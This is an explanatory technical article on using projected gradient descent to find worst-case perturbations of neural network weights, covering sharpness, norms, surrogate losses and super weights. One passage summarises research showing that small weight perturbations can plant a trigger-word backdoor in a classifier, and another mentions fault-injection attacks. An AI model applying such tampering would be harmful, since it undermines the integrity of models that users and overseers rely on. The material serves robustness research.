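# Projected gradient descent for finding worst-case parameter perturbations

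## Parameters, losses and worst-case perturbations

Projected gradient descent can be used to search for a small change to a trained neural network's parameters that damages the network as much as possible. Researchers use this search to measure how fragile a network is, and some training methods use a short version of it to make networks sturdier. In large language models, researchers have used it to find directions along which every measured ability collapses, although random changes of the same length do no harm.

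A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of numbers called *parameters*, or weights. θ denotes the whole list and d its length. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba, d is about seven billion. The *loss* L(θ) is a single number that measures how poorly the network performs on a set of examples, and it is high when the network gives the right answers a low probability. Training lowers the loss using the *gradient*, a list of d slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when one parameter increases and the others stay fixed. Together, the slopes give the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so training takes many small steps in the opposite direction.

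If a network has only two parameters, we can picture its loss as the height of the ground on a map whose coordinates are the parameters. Training moves downhill to a valley floor. Suppose that near the floor the loss is 50a² + ½b², where a and b are the distances of the two parameters from their trained values. The valley is then steep in the a direction and almost level in the b direction. A *perturbation* δ is a step away from the trained parameters θ, giving a network with parameters θ + δ. A step of 0.1 in the a direction raises the loss by 0.5, while a step of the same size in the b direction raises it by only 0.005.

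To compare steps, we measure their size with a *norm*. The ℓ2 (Euclidean) norm is a step's straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest entry, ignoring signs. The step (0.03, 0.04) has an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04. The *radius* ρ is the largest size allowed. On the map, the steps within that radius fill a disc under the ℓ2 norm and a square under the ℓ∞ norm. With more parameters, the disc becomes a ball and the square becomes a box.

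### The worst step and the average step

The problem is to find the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta)$$

The δ that reaches this maximum is the worst-case perturbation, and the *worst-case sharpness* is the maximum minus the original loss L(θ). In the trench, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the worst-case perturbation is a step straight across, and the sharpness is 0.5. Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a real network, because its loss surface has billions of dimensions and many separate peaks. A search therefore gives a lower bound on the sharpness. Finding a damaging perturbation proves that damage of that size is possible, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

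The worst-case rise in loss can be compared with the average rise over random draws of δ. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) defines both quantities, using Gaussian noise for the average. For steps of length 0.1 in random directions, the average rise in the trench is about 0.25, half the worst case. The average is this close to the worst case because the trench has only two dimensions, so a random step usually has a fair share of its length in the steep direction. With billions of parameters, a random step has almost none of its length in any one steep direction, so the average can be a much smaller fraction of the worst case.

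In the average-case definition, ρ is the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter, so the noise typically has length ρ√d rather than ρ. A fair comparison with the worst case therefore has to match the lengths. In the trench, for example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.505 on average, which is more than the worst case at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, because the noise is typically longer.

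In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) shifted every parameter of ResNet-34, an image classifier that labels 72.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, up or down by 0.001. Accuracy stayed within a tenth of a percentage point of the original when they chose the signs at random, but fell to 22.2% when they took the signs from the gradient. They calculated the gradient's signs once, without any search, so the worst perturbation of this size is at least as damaging. The gap between random and gradient signs varies a good deal between networks. An LSTM, an older kind of language model, showed no measurable change at 0.001 with either choice, and at 0.01 the gradient's signs raised its log perplexity (a measure of prediction error) only from 4.25 to 4.52.

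"Sharpness" has a second common meaning. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) both use the word for the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction, which is the top eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. When the ℓ2 radius ρ is small, worst-case sharpness at a minimum is about ½ρ² times this eigenvalue. In the trench, the eigenvalue is 100, so worst-case sharpness is about ½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5. Away from a minimum, the slope dominates, and the loss rises by roughly ρ times the length of the gradient.

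### What the two quantities tell a user

Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, moves a model's parameters in a direction that is neither random nor chosen to raise the original loss. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) relates the resulting rise in that loss to the curvature along the fine-tuning direction times the squared distance moved. The worst-case rise at that distance is an upper bound on the rise from fine-tuning. The average over random directions doesn't provide such a bound, but it takes little compute and can still be informative. *TuneAhead* (2026) measures the average rise under Gaussian noise after a short trial run and uses it as an input when predicting the outcome of a full fine-tuning run.

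Compression is closer to the random case. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer digits, so rounding moves each one by a bounded amount and the total change lies inside an ℓ∞ box. There is no reason to expect rounding errors to line up with the gradient, so the average loss over random δ usually predicts their effect better than the worst case does. The worst-case loss in the box is an upper bound on the loss from any pattern of rounding.

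The average loss over random perturbations is almost irrelevant to an attacker who can write to the parameters. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) describes fault-injection attacks that flip bits in the memory that stores a model. The worst-case loss over perturbations of a given size is an upper bound on the loss such an attack can cause. Many attackers, however, want the model to keep working. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020) searched an ℓ∞ box for parameters that preserve ordinary answers but produce a chosen answer whenever a trigger word appears. On a film-review classifier, changing each parameter by at most 0.01 was enough for the trigger to work 92% of the time, while ordinary accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. Worst-case sharpness does not directly measure vulnerability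 to this kind of tampering, which requires a different objective.

### Perturbing the parameters or the input

Most work on adversarial attacks perturbs the network's input rather than its parameters. An *adversarial example* is an input, typically an image, with a small alteration that makes the network err. In the notation above, δ then perturbs the input x instead of θ. The two problems have similar mathematical forms but differ considerably in practice.

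An attacker can craft a different input perturbation for each example, but a parameter perturbation is a single change that affects every input. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) calls the input version a "local" worst case and the parameter version a "global" one, because the search for the latter has to raise the loss over many examples together. Anyone who can send a query can attack through the input, whereas changing the parameters requires control of the model file, the memory or the training process.

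Parameter and input perturbations differ even more when the input is text, because a parameter can change by a millionth but a prompt can only change by whole tokens (words or pieces of words). In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), the gradient-guided attack on a prompt picks positions at random, uses the gradient to shortlist the 50 replacement tokens with the largest predicted rise in loss, and then tests those tokens directly. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to act against its safety training, are also input perturbations in a broad sense, though many of them are not small by any norm.

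Robustness to input perturbations does not guarantee robustness to parameter perturbations, or the reverse. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that an image classifier trained against input attacks was less robust to parameter perturbations than an ordinary one. Training against parameter perturbations only slightly improved robustness to input attacks. At the first layer of a language model, a change to the parameters can produce the same internal signal as a change to the input. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use this mathematical link to argue that the two kinds of fragility are related, but they describe the analysis as heuristic, and it covers only the first layer.

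### Where the method came from

The idea of maximising the loss around trained parameters came from trying to explain why networks trained with large batches tend to do worse on new data than networks trained with small ones, even when both fit the training data equally well. A batch is the set of examples over which the gradient is averaged at each step. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, suspected that large batches lead to sharper minima. They searched for the highest loss in a small box around the trained parameters, where each parameter θᵢ could move by at most ε(|θᵢ| + 1). Their score was the rise in loss divided by one plus the original loss, times 100. For one image classifier with ε = 0.001, the score was about 29 after small-batch training and 707 after large-batch training. They also found that the loss rose steeply only within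 a small part of the parameter space, about 5% of it in their example, and was fairly flat elsewhere.

Keskar and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser for problems with box limits, rather than projected gradient descent. They ran only ten iterations because each evaluation of the loss took a lot of computation. Their score is still in use: *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the same normalisation to models that control robots. They also linked sharpness to performance on new data, but Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this link on modern networks and found little correlation. In several cases, sharper minima did better on data unlike the training set. It is therefore safer to treat worst-case sharpness as a measure of sensitivity to parameter changes than as a measure of model quality.

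The search method came from work on perturbing inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) framed an attack as maximising the loss over a set of allowed changes to an image, and made projected gradient descent the standard way to do this. The attack repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the loss. Whenever the accumulated change leaves the allowed set, the attack replaces it with the nearest allowed change, an operation called *projection*.

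The name "projected gradient descent" is awkward because the search for a worst-case perturbation increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe the method as projected gradient descent "on the negative loss function", which is the same as gradient ascent on the loss. The older name stuck because the general method for constrained problems is stated for minimisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues call the same procedure "projected gradient ascent". Garg and colleagues do use descent, because their attack minimises a loss that is low when the backdoor works.

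By 2020 several groups had applied projected gradient descent to parameters. Garg and colleagues wrote, fairly, that the term "adversarial perturbation" had until then referred only to inputs. Keskar and colleagues had maximised the loss over parameters four years earlier, but they called it sharpness. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* used projected gradient steps on inputs and parameters together during training, and Chen and colleagues later applied the search to language models with billions of parameters.

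### How to read a landscape plot

Results in this field often appear as a curve called a *loss landscape*. The curve is a one-dimensional slice of the loss surface, since the full surface can't be drawn for a model with billions of parameters. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual method, which is to fix a direction δ, move the parameters to θ + αδ, and plot the loss against the multiplier α. The trained network is at α = 0. The curve shows the loss only along δ, so the loss can be flat along a random δ and still rise steeply in another direction.

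Chen and colleagues plot benchmark scores instead of the loss. They flip and rescale each score so that the best value on the curve becomes 0 and the worst becomes 1. For example, in a random direction, Qwen2.5-7B's coding score peaks at 0.89, is 0.80 at α = 0.003 and eventually reaches zero, so the point at α = 0.003 is plotted at about 0.1.

On the horizontal axis, α corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of α√d, because Chen and colleagues scale every direction to length √d. A random direction whose entries come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 typically has this length, since each of its d squared entries averages 1. Along such a direction, α is also the standard deviation of the change to each parameter. For seven billion parameters, √d is about 84,000, so even an α of 0.003 means an ℓ2 distance of 251.

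Fine-tuning moves the parameters a much shorter distance. Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 3.14 for one run on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and 0.071 for a run on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. On the plotted α scale, these distances are about 0.00004 and 0.0000008. The smallest nonzero α in their published scores for random directions is 0.0005, a distance of 42, so both runs would appear almost on the vertical axis.

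Loss curves from different networks are also hard to compare, because the same function can look sharp or flat depending on how its parameters are scaled. Li and colleagues point out that in many networks, multiplying the parameters of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged. A step of fixed length is then smaller relative to the first layer and larger relative to the second. In their experiments with an image classifier, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one looked sharp. Adding weight decay, a training term that shrinks parameters, reversed this, but the small-batch network did better on new data in both cases.

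## The search algorithm, step by step

Projected gradient descent builds a damaging perturbation out of many small moves. Each move follows the slope at the point that the previous move reached. For a network with parameters θ, the search runs as follows:

1. Choose a set of examples, a differentiable loss L, a norm, a radius ρ and a step size η.
2. Draw a small random perturbation δ.
3. Compute the loss at θ + δ and the gradient g at that point.
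4. If the loss is the highest so far, save a copy of δ.
5. Step uphill by replacing δ with δ + ηg.
6. Project: if the new δ is too large, replace it with the nearest allowed perturbation.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 a fixed number of times, check the loss at the final δ, and return the best δ found.

In symbols, with P for projection, one round is

$$\delta_{t+1} = P\big(\delta_t + \eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\delta_t)\big)$$

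The parameters θ stay fixed, and only δ changes. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) addresses the related problem of finding the input that maximises a trained network's output, and describes this same update as the standard approach.

The search recomputes the gradient in every round because the slope changes as δ grows, and the gradient at θ gives the best direction only for very short steps. Even so, Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks* that the search moves toward a local maximum within the allowed set, which need not be the highest one. The search saves the best δ it has found because a step can overshoot a peak and land lower on the far side.

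The result depends on whether the search runs on each batch separately or on all the data together. Andriushchenko and colleagues split 2,048 training examples into eight batches, ran a separate 20-step search on each and averaged the results. Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), also searched each batch separately, using 128 test images at a time. Because separate searches give every batch its own worst perturbation, the average rise in loss is at least as large as the rise from any single perturbation applied to all the batches, and usually larger. Measuring the worst rise for a single perturbed model requires searching for one δ on all the data together.

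Some searches save computation by drawing a new batch for each step. The losses from different steps are then not comparable, because a batch of hard examples has a high loss under almost any δ. Step 4 of these searches therefore needs to compare the candidates on a fixed set of examples.

### Projection onto a ball, a sphere or a box

For an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ, the projection is

$$P(\delta) = \delta\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\rho}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

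Projection onto the ball leaves a perturbation inside it unchanged and shrinks a longer one to length ρ without changing its direction. For an ℓ∞ box, the projection clips each entry to the range [−ρ, ρ], which usually changes the direction. With ρ = 0.1, the perturbation (0.3, 0.04) becomes about (0.099, 0.013) under the ball projection and (0.1, 0.04) under clipping.

Finding the nearest allowed point can be a hard optimisation problem for an awkwardly shaped set. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* notes that for a box, the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates. The same is true for the ball, which takes one pass over δ to compute its length and another to rescale it. Both projections take little computation compared with the gradient.

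Chen and colleagues fix the length of the perturbation instead of capping it, so that the worst direction and the random directions have equal length. The allowed set is then the surface of the ball, a sphere, and the projection is

$$P(\delta) = \rho\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

This formula shrinks long perturbations but also stretches short ones. With ρ = 0.1, it turns (0.03, 0.04) into (0.06, 0.08), while the ball projection leaves (0.03, 0.04) unchanged.

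If the loss keeps rising out to the radius, fixing the perturbation's length and capping it give the same answer, because the highest point in the ball lies on its surface. They differ when the loss peaks closer in. Suppose the loss along the steepest direction peaks at a distance of 0.05 and has fallen halfway back by 0.1. A search in a ball of radius 0.1 can stop at the peak, but a search on the sphere can only reach points at a distance of exactly 0.1. As the radius grows, the maximum over the ball never falls, because a larger ball contains the smaller one, but the maximum over the sphere can. It can even be lower than the original loss, because δ = 0 is not on the sphere.

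Fixing the length of δ also changes where the search stops. The projection cancels the part of the gradient parallel to δ, so only the perpendicular part moves δ. The search stops when the gradient and δ point along the same line.

### Why the start is random

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so a search that starts there with δ = 0 never moves, however steeply the loss rises nearby. Starting with a small random δ is enough to fix this, because the gradient is nonzero a short distance from the minimum.

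Miyato and colleagues encountered an exact form of this problem in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), a training method that perturbs a network's inputs. Their loss is the divergence between the network's outputs with and without the perturbation. This loss is zero when there is no perturbation and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero, however well the network is trained. They therefore compute the gradient at a small random perturbation, one millionth of a random unit vector. The same problem arises when the damage from a parameter perturbation is measured as divergence from the original model's outputs.

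With an ordinary loss, the gradient at the trained parameters is usually small but not zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that pre-trained language models don't reach a true minimum. The gradient also depends on the data, so even if it is zero on the training set, it may not be zero on a few hundred benchmark questions. A search from δ = 0 would move in these cases, but its first step would follow the remaining slope, and repeated runs on the same data would all take the same path. Random starts allow different runs to reach different peaks.

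### Replacing a score with a surrogate loss

The search needs a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, but a benchmark score that marks each answer right or wrong changes in jumps. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and the most likely wrong answer 0.30. A tiny change to the parameters might shift these to 0.59 and 0.31. The model still picks the right answer, so its score on that question stays at 1. The score drops to 0 only where the two probabilities cross, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction to follow.

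Researchers therefore maximize a *surrogate*, a smooth loss that tends to rise as the score falls. The usual choice is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, averaged over the examples. In the case above, it rises from 0.51 to 0.53 even though the score doesn't change. Chen and colleagues define their worst-case problem using a benchmark score but solve it with stochastic gradient descent, which requires a smooth loss instead.

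Cross-entropy gives an upper bound on the number of errors. If the model picks a wrong answer, the right answer has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least 0.69. A low average loss therefore guarantees few errors, but the average loss can also be high without many errors. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) identifies this as a basic weakness of attacks on inputs, and the same argument applies to perturbing parameters.

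A search that maximises cross-entropy can miss a perturbation that makes the model answer wrongly. Suppose a question has ten possible answers and there are two candidate perturbations, A and B. Under A, the right answer gets a probability of 0.11 and each wrong answer about 0.099, so the model still picks the right answer, with a loss of 2.21. Under B, the right answer gets 0.49 and one wrong answer gets 0.51, so the model picks the wrong answer, but the loss is only 0.71. The search would select A because its loss is higher.

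According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the surrogate can be arbitrarily large while the true error is zero, so even a perfect search may not produce an error. With a fixed number of answers K, the top answer has a probability of at least 1/K, so if it is correct, the loss is at most ln K. For a language model choosing among 100,000 tokens, that limit is about 11.5, so the loss can rise a lot without a single wrong token.

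A search can also waste steps on examples that the model already gets wrong. Cross-entropy has no upper limit on those examples and keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in its mistake. Stutz and colleagues saw this in image classifiers under input attack, where the average loss reached about 4, well above the 2.3 that a classifier would get by spreading its probability evenly over the ten classes. Most of the excess came from extremely high losses on images that the classifier already mislabelled. On average, changes in the loss above 2.3 had little effect on the error rate.

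Free-form text adds another source of disagreement, because many different sentences can be correct. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to a model's parameters, the model still refused a harmful request but worded its refusal differently. In such a case, cross-entropy against one fixed wording can rise while the safety score stays the same.

If the score collapses at θ + δ, the damage is real, whichever loss the search used to find δ. But if the surrogate loss rises and the score holds, another perturbation of the same size may still break the model. It is therefore best to measure the score at several of the perturbations visited, not only at the one with the highest surrogate loss.

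A different surrogate, such as the margin, can also help. The margin is the model's score for the best wrong answer minus its score for the right one. It is positive exactly when the model errs, so a search that makes it positive on a single example has found a real failure. Averaging margins over many examples brings back part of the problem, because a large positive margin on one question can outweigh small negative margins on the rest.

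### A worked example

The two-parameter valley from earlier has the loss L = ½(100a² + b²), where a and b are the distances from the minimum. Its gradient is (100a, b). In this example, the perturbation has a fixed length of 0.1 and the step size is 0.01. The search starts with the perturbation (0.01, 0.0995), which points almost straight along the valley floor.

The gradient at the start is (1, 0.0995). Multiplying it by the step size and adding the result to δ gives (0.02, 0.1005). This point is 0.1025 from the minimum, so the projection shrinks it to (0.0195, 0.0981). The first step has nearly doubled a and slightly reduced b, and the loss has risen from 0.010 to 0.024. Later steps repeat the calculation:

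| Step | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0995 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.0195 | 0.0981 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.0367 | 0.0930 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.0615 | 0.0788 | 0.192 |
| 4 | 0.0840 | 0.0543 | 0.354 |
| 5 | 0.0951 | 0.0311 | 0.452 |
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0011 | 0.500 |

The perturbation turns from the valley floor toward the steep wall. The search has found less than 40% of the maximum damage after three steps and nearly all of it after ten. Stopping after one or two steps would have suggested that perturbations in this valley do almost no damage.

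A search that starts at exactly (0, 0.1) gets stuck there. The gradient at that point is (0, 0.1), which points along the floor, so the projection returns δ to the same point after every step and the loss stays at 0.005. A random start avoids this because its component in the steep direction is almost never exactly zero.

Capping the length of δ gives the same path from this start, because every uphill step leaves the ball and the projection brings δ back to its surface. A cap also lets the search start much closer to the minimum. If δ starts in the same direction but at one hundredth of the length, it grows for nine steps without being projected and reaches the surface on the tenth, pointing in the same direction as in the last row of the table.

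### The link to power iteration

The same behaviour appears in any number of dimensions when the loss is quadratic. Near a minimum,

$$L(\theta+\delta)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where H, the *Hessian*, is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. The gradient is then Hδ, so one round on the sphere is

$$\delta \leftarrow \rho\,\frac{(I+\eta H)\,\delta}{\|(I+\eta H)\,\delta\|_2}$$

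where I is the identity matrix, which leaves δ unchanged. An *eigenvector* of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its *eigenvalue* λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Each step multiplies the part of δ along an eigenvector by 1 + ηλ, and the projection then rescales all the parts equally. The part with the highest curvature gains on the others in every round until it dominates.

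*Power iteration* is a standard way to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling it. *Generalized power method for sparse principal component analysis* (2008) treats it as a special case of a general gradient method for maximising a convex function on a sphere. Power iteration multiplies by H, whereas projected gradient descent multiplies by I + ηH. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors, but the methods converge at different speeds. In the valley, a step size of 0.01 multiplies a by 2 and b by 1.01 before each projection, so the ratio of a to b grows by a factor of 1.98. Multiplying by H alone would increase the ratio by a factor of 100 and raise the loss to 0.495 in one step.

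The slower version is safer when the loss curves downwards in some directions. Suppose the highest curvature is 100 and the lowest is −200. Multiplying by H alone amplifies the −200 direction most, because only the size of the factor matters, so the search ends up in the direction where the loss falls fastest. With a step size of 0.01, the factors are 2 and −1, so the search finds the direction of curvature 100. With any step size above 0.02, it finds the −200 direction instead. Such extreme downward curvature may be rare in trained networks. In the image classifiers that Stutz and colleagues examined, the most negative curvature was between 3% and 24% of the size of the most positive.

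The growth factors also explain why a random start works in a huge space. A random vector has only about 1/√d of its length along any one direction, or about 1/84,000 for seven billion parameters. If one direction had a curvature of 100 and all the others a curvature of 1, the component of δ along the high-curvature direction would still outgrow the rest of δ combined after 17 steps of size 0.01. A real network has many directions of intermediate curvature, which slow the search. If the second-highest curvature were 90, the ratio of the component along the top direction to the component along the second would grow by only about 5% per step. The slow progress would matter little, because a perturbation of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.45 along the second direction, compared with 0.50 along the top one.

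A quadratic rises equally on both sides of its minimum, so power iteration finds an eigenvector only up to sign. Real losses can rise more on one side than the other, so *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) tries both signs and keeps the one with the larger effect. For parameters, this takes one extra evaluation of the loss, at θ − δ.

The match with power iteration weakens away from a minimum and at larger radii. For a gradient of length G and a top curvature of λ, the rises from slope and curvature given earlier, ρG and ½ρ²λ, are equal at ρ = 2G/λ. At much smaller radii, the search returns the direction of the gradient. At large radii, the Hessian changes along the way, and the search may move away from the original eigenvector. Rothen and colleagues applied both methods to networks that identify Higgs boson decays. They used projected gradient ascent to follow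 the rise in loss over a finite distance, and power iteration to estimate the largest curvatures at the minimum.

### Compute and memory

Each step needs one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes all d slopes together. This takes about as much computation as a training step on the same examples. Twenty steps over a million tokens of text therefore take about as much computation as training on 20 million tokens, which is tiny compared with the trillions used to pre-train a large language model. Restarts and trials of different step sizes multiply this computation.

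The search needs only gradients, so it never has to build the Hessian H, which would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for seven billion parameters. Miyato and colleagues estimate the product of H and a direction from the change in the gradient over a very short distance, and each round of their power iteration takes one backward pass. They found that one round was enough for good results in training. Measuring worst-case damage takes more rounds, as the slow first steps in the valley show.

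Memory is often the tighter limit. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, a perturbation of seven billion parameters takes up 14 GB. The original parameters and the gradient each need another 14 GB, so the search uses 42 GB before counting the intermediate results of the forward pass. The saved copy of the best δ adds another 14 GB, though it can be stored on disk until the end.

Sixteen bits may also be too coarse for small perturbations. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for language models, the numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If the search adds less than half that gap to a parameter of 0.02, the sum rounds back to the original value. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over seven billion parameters changes each one by only 0.000012, so rounding would erase it from every parameter of that size. The model would then appear robust because the search had barely changed it.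 Storing θ + δ at 32 bits avoids the problem but doubles the memory for those numbers to 28 GB.

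## How the norm and its scaling shape the result

The choice of norm can affect how much damage a search finds and which parameters it alters, even if the network and data stay the same.

The effect is easiest to calculate for very short steps, over which the slopes in the gradient g barely change. A perturbation δ then raises the loss by about

$$g\cdot\delta = g_1\delta_1+g_2\delta_2+\dots+g_d\delta_d$$

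For this *linearised* loss, we can write down the best step within the radius without running a search.

### The best single step under each norm

Under the ℓ2 norm, the best step follows the gradient:

$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

The product g·δ is the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. If δ has a fixed length ρ, the product is largest when δ points the same way as g, and the loss then rises by ρ‖g‖₂.

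Under the ℓ∞ norm, each parameter can move by up to ρ, regardless of how far the others move. The best step therefore moves every parameter by the full ρ, however small its slope. It moves a parameter up if the slope is positive and down if it is negative, which gives δ = ρ·sign(g). The loss rises by ρ times the sum of the absolute slopes.

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of δ's entries, so all the parameters share one budget, ρ. Moving parameter i by one unit changes the loss by |gᵢ|, so the best step puts the whole budget on the parameter with the largest |gᵢ| and raises the loss by ρ times that value.

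For the gradient g = (4, 2, 2, 1), which has an ℓ2 length of 5, the three steps are:

| Norm | Radius | Best step | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1 | (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, give one formula for the whole family of ℓp norms:

$$\delta=\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{|g|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

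With p = 2, q is also 2 and the step follows the gradient. With p = ∞, q is 1 and every entry of the step has the same size. As p falls towards 1, q grows without limit and the parameter with the steepest slope dominates the step. Multi-step searches often use the same directions. For instance, Andriushchenko and colleagues step along the signs of the gradient under an ℓ∞ constraint and along the gradient under an ℓ2 constraint.

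These norms treat the parameters as one long list, but most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices. The *spectral norm* takes this into account. It is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adding a perturbation of spectral norm ρ to the matrix changes the output by at most ρ times the length of the input. A spectral limit therefore limits how much the layer's output changes, rather than how far the parameters move.

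To find the best step, write the gradient for the matrix as G = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the *singular values*, which are the factors by which G stretches along those directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, so the limit applies to each singular value separately, much as the ℓ∞ limit applies to each entry. The best step brings them all up to the limit:

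$$\delta=\rho\,UV^{\top}$$

A spectral step of radius ρ raises the loss by ρ times the sum of the gradient's singular values. Suppose these are 4 and 1, and the radius is 1. The ℓ2 step has singular values in the same 4 to 1 ratio and raises the loss by 4.12. The spectral step has equal singular values and raises the loss by 5, but its ℓ2 length is 1.41 rather than 1.

The spectral and ℓ2 steps differ only when the gradient has several nonzero singular values. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has only one nonzero singular value and both norms give the same step. A gradient averaged over many tokens usually has many nonzero singular values.

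### Converting between radii

The same radius can set very different limits under different norms. With g = (4, 2, 2, 1) and a radius of 1, the ℓ∞ step raises the loss by 9 and the ℓ2 step by only 5. However, the ℓ∞ step is twice as long in Euclidean length, and an ℓ2 step of length 2 would raise the loss by 10.

For d parameters, the sizes of any perturbation satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty,\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\|\delta\|_1\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_2$$

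In a model with d parameters, the corners of an ℓ∞ box of radius 0.001 are at an ℓ2 distance of 0.001√d from its center. That distance is 0.002 for four parameters and about 84 for seven billion. Sun and colleagues shifted each parameter of ResNet-34 by 0.001, and because the network has about 22 million parameters, the total ℓ2 distance was about 4.7. Similarly, a perturbation of a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix can have a spectral norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of 64.

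Converting the radius puts two perturbations on the same scale, but the sets they come from still have different shapes. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the box of radius 0.001 has radius 0.001, and the smallest ℓ2 ball containing the box has radius 84, so no single ℓ2 radius is equivalent to the box. The best comparison is to measure the ℓ2 length of the perturbation that the box search found, then run an ℓ2 search with that radius.

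In the example, a step along the signs of the gradient increases the linearised loss 90% as much as the ℓ2 step of the same ℓ2 length. In a large network whose slopes followed a Gaussian distribution, it would increase it about 80% as much. The fraction is smaller when a few slopes are much steeper than the rest.

### Changing only a few parameters

The ℓ1 step changes a single parameter. Another way to keep a perturbation sparse is to let at most k parameters change. This also requires a limit on size, such as an ℓ2 radius ρ, because otherwise one parameter could move any distance. The best step under both limits keeps the k gradient entries with the largest absolute values, sets the others to zero and scales the result to length ρ. For a gradient g = (4, 2, 2, 1), k = 2 and ρ = 1, the loss rises by 4.47, compared with 5 when all four parameters can move.

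Language models can depend far more heavily on a single weight than the same calculation suggests. If the slopes of a model's seven billion parameters were Gaussian, a step in the steepest one alone would gain less than 0.01% as much as an ℓ2 step of the same length.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, to zero. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70% to 35%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 74% to under 1%. When they instead kept this weight, which they call a *super weight*, and zeroed the 7,000 largest others, average accuracy was still 69%, even though some of those 7,000 were larger than the super weight.

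They found super weights without using the gradient of the loss. In a single pass over one prompt, they looked for unusually large numbers entering and leaving the "down projection", the last weight matrix in a feed-forward layer. If one input channel and one output channel both spike, the weight that connects them is the candidate. They removed it and repeated the procedure until the spikes were much smaller. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the highest count, six.

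The super weight in Llama-7B produces one huge activation, called the "super activation", which passes almost unchanged through the later layers. Zeroing the weight shrinks this activation by 75% and makes the model put far more probability on common words and punctuation. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicts "cold" with 81% probability, while the altered model's top prediction is "the", with 9%.

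Qiu suggests in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that one number could have such wide effects because normalisation layers divide a signal by its overall size. A huge entry therefore makes all the others smaller, and removing it changes their scale. This can't be the whole explanation in Llama-7B, because Yu and colleagues recovered only about 42% of the lost quality when they zeroed the weight but restored the super activation.

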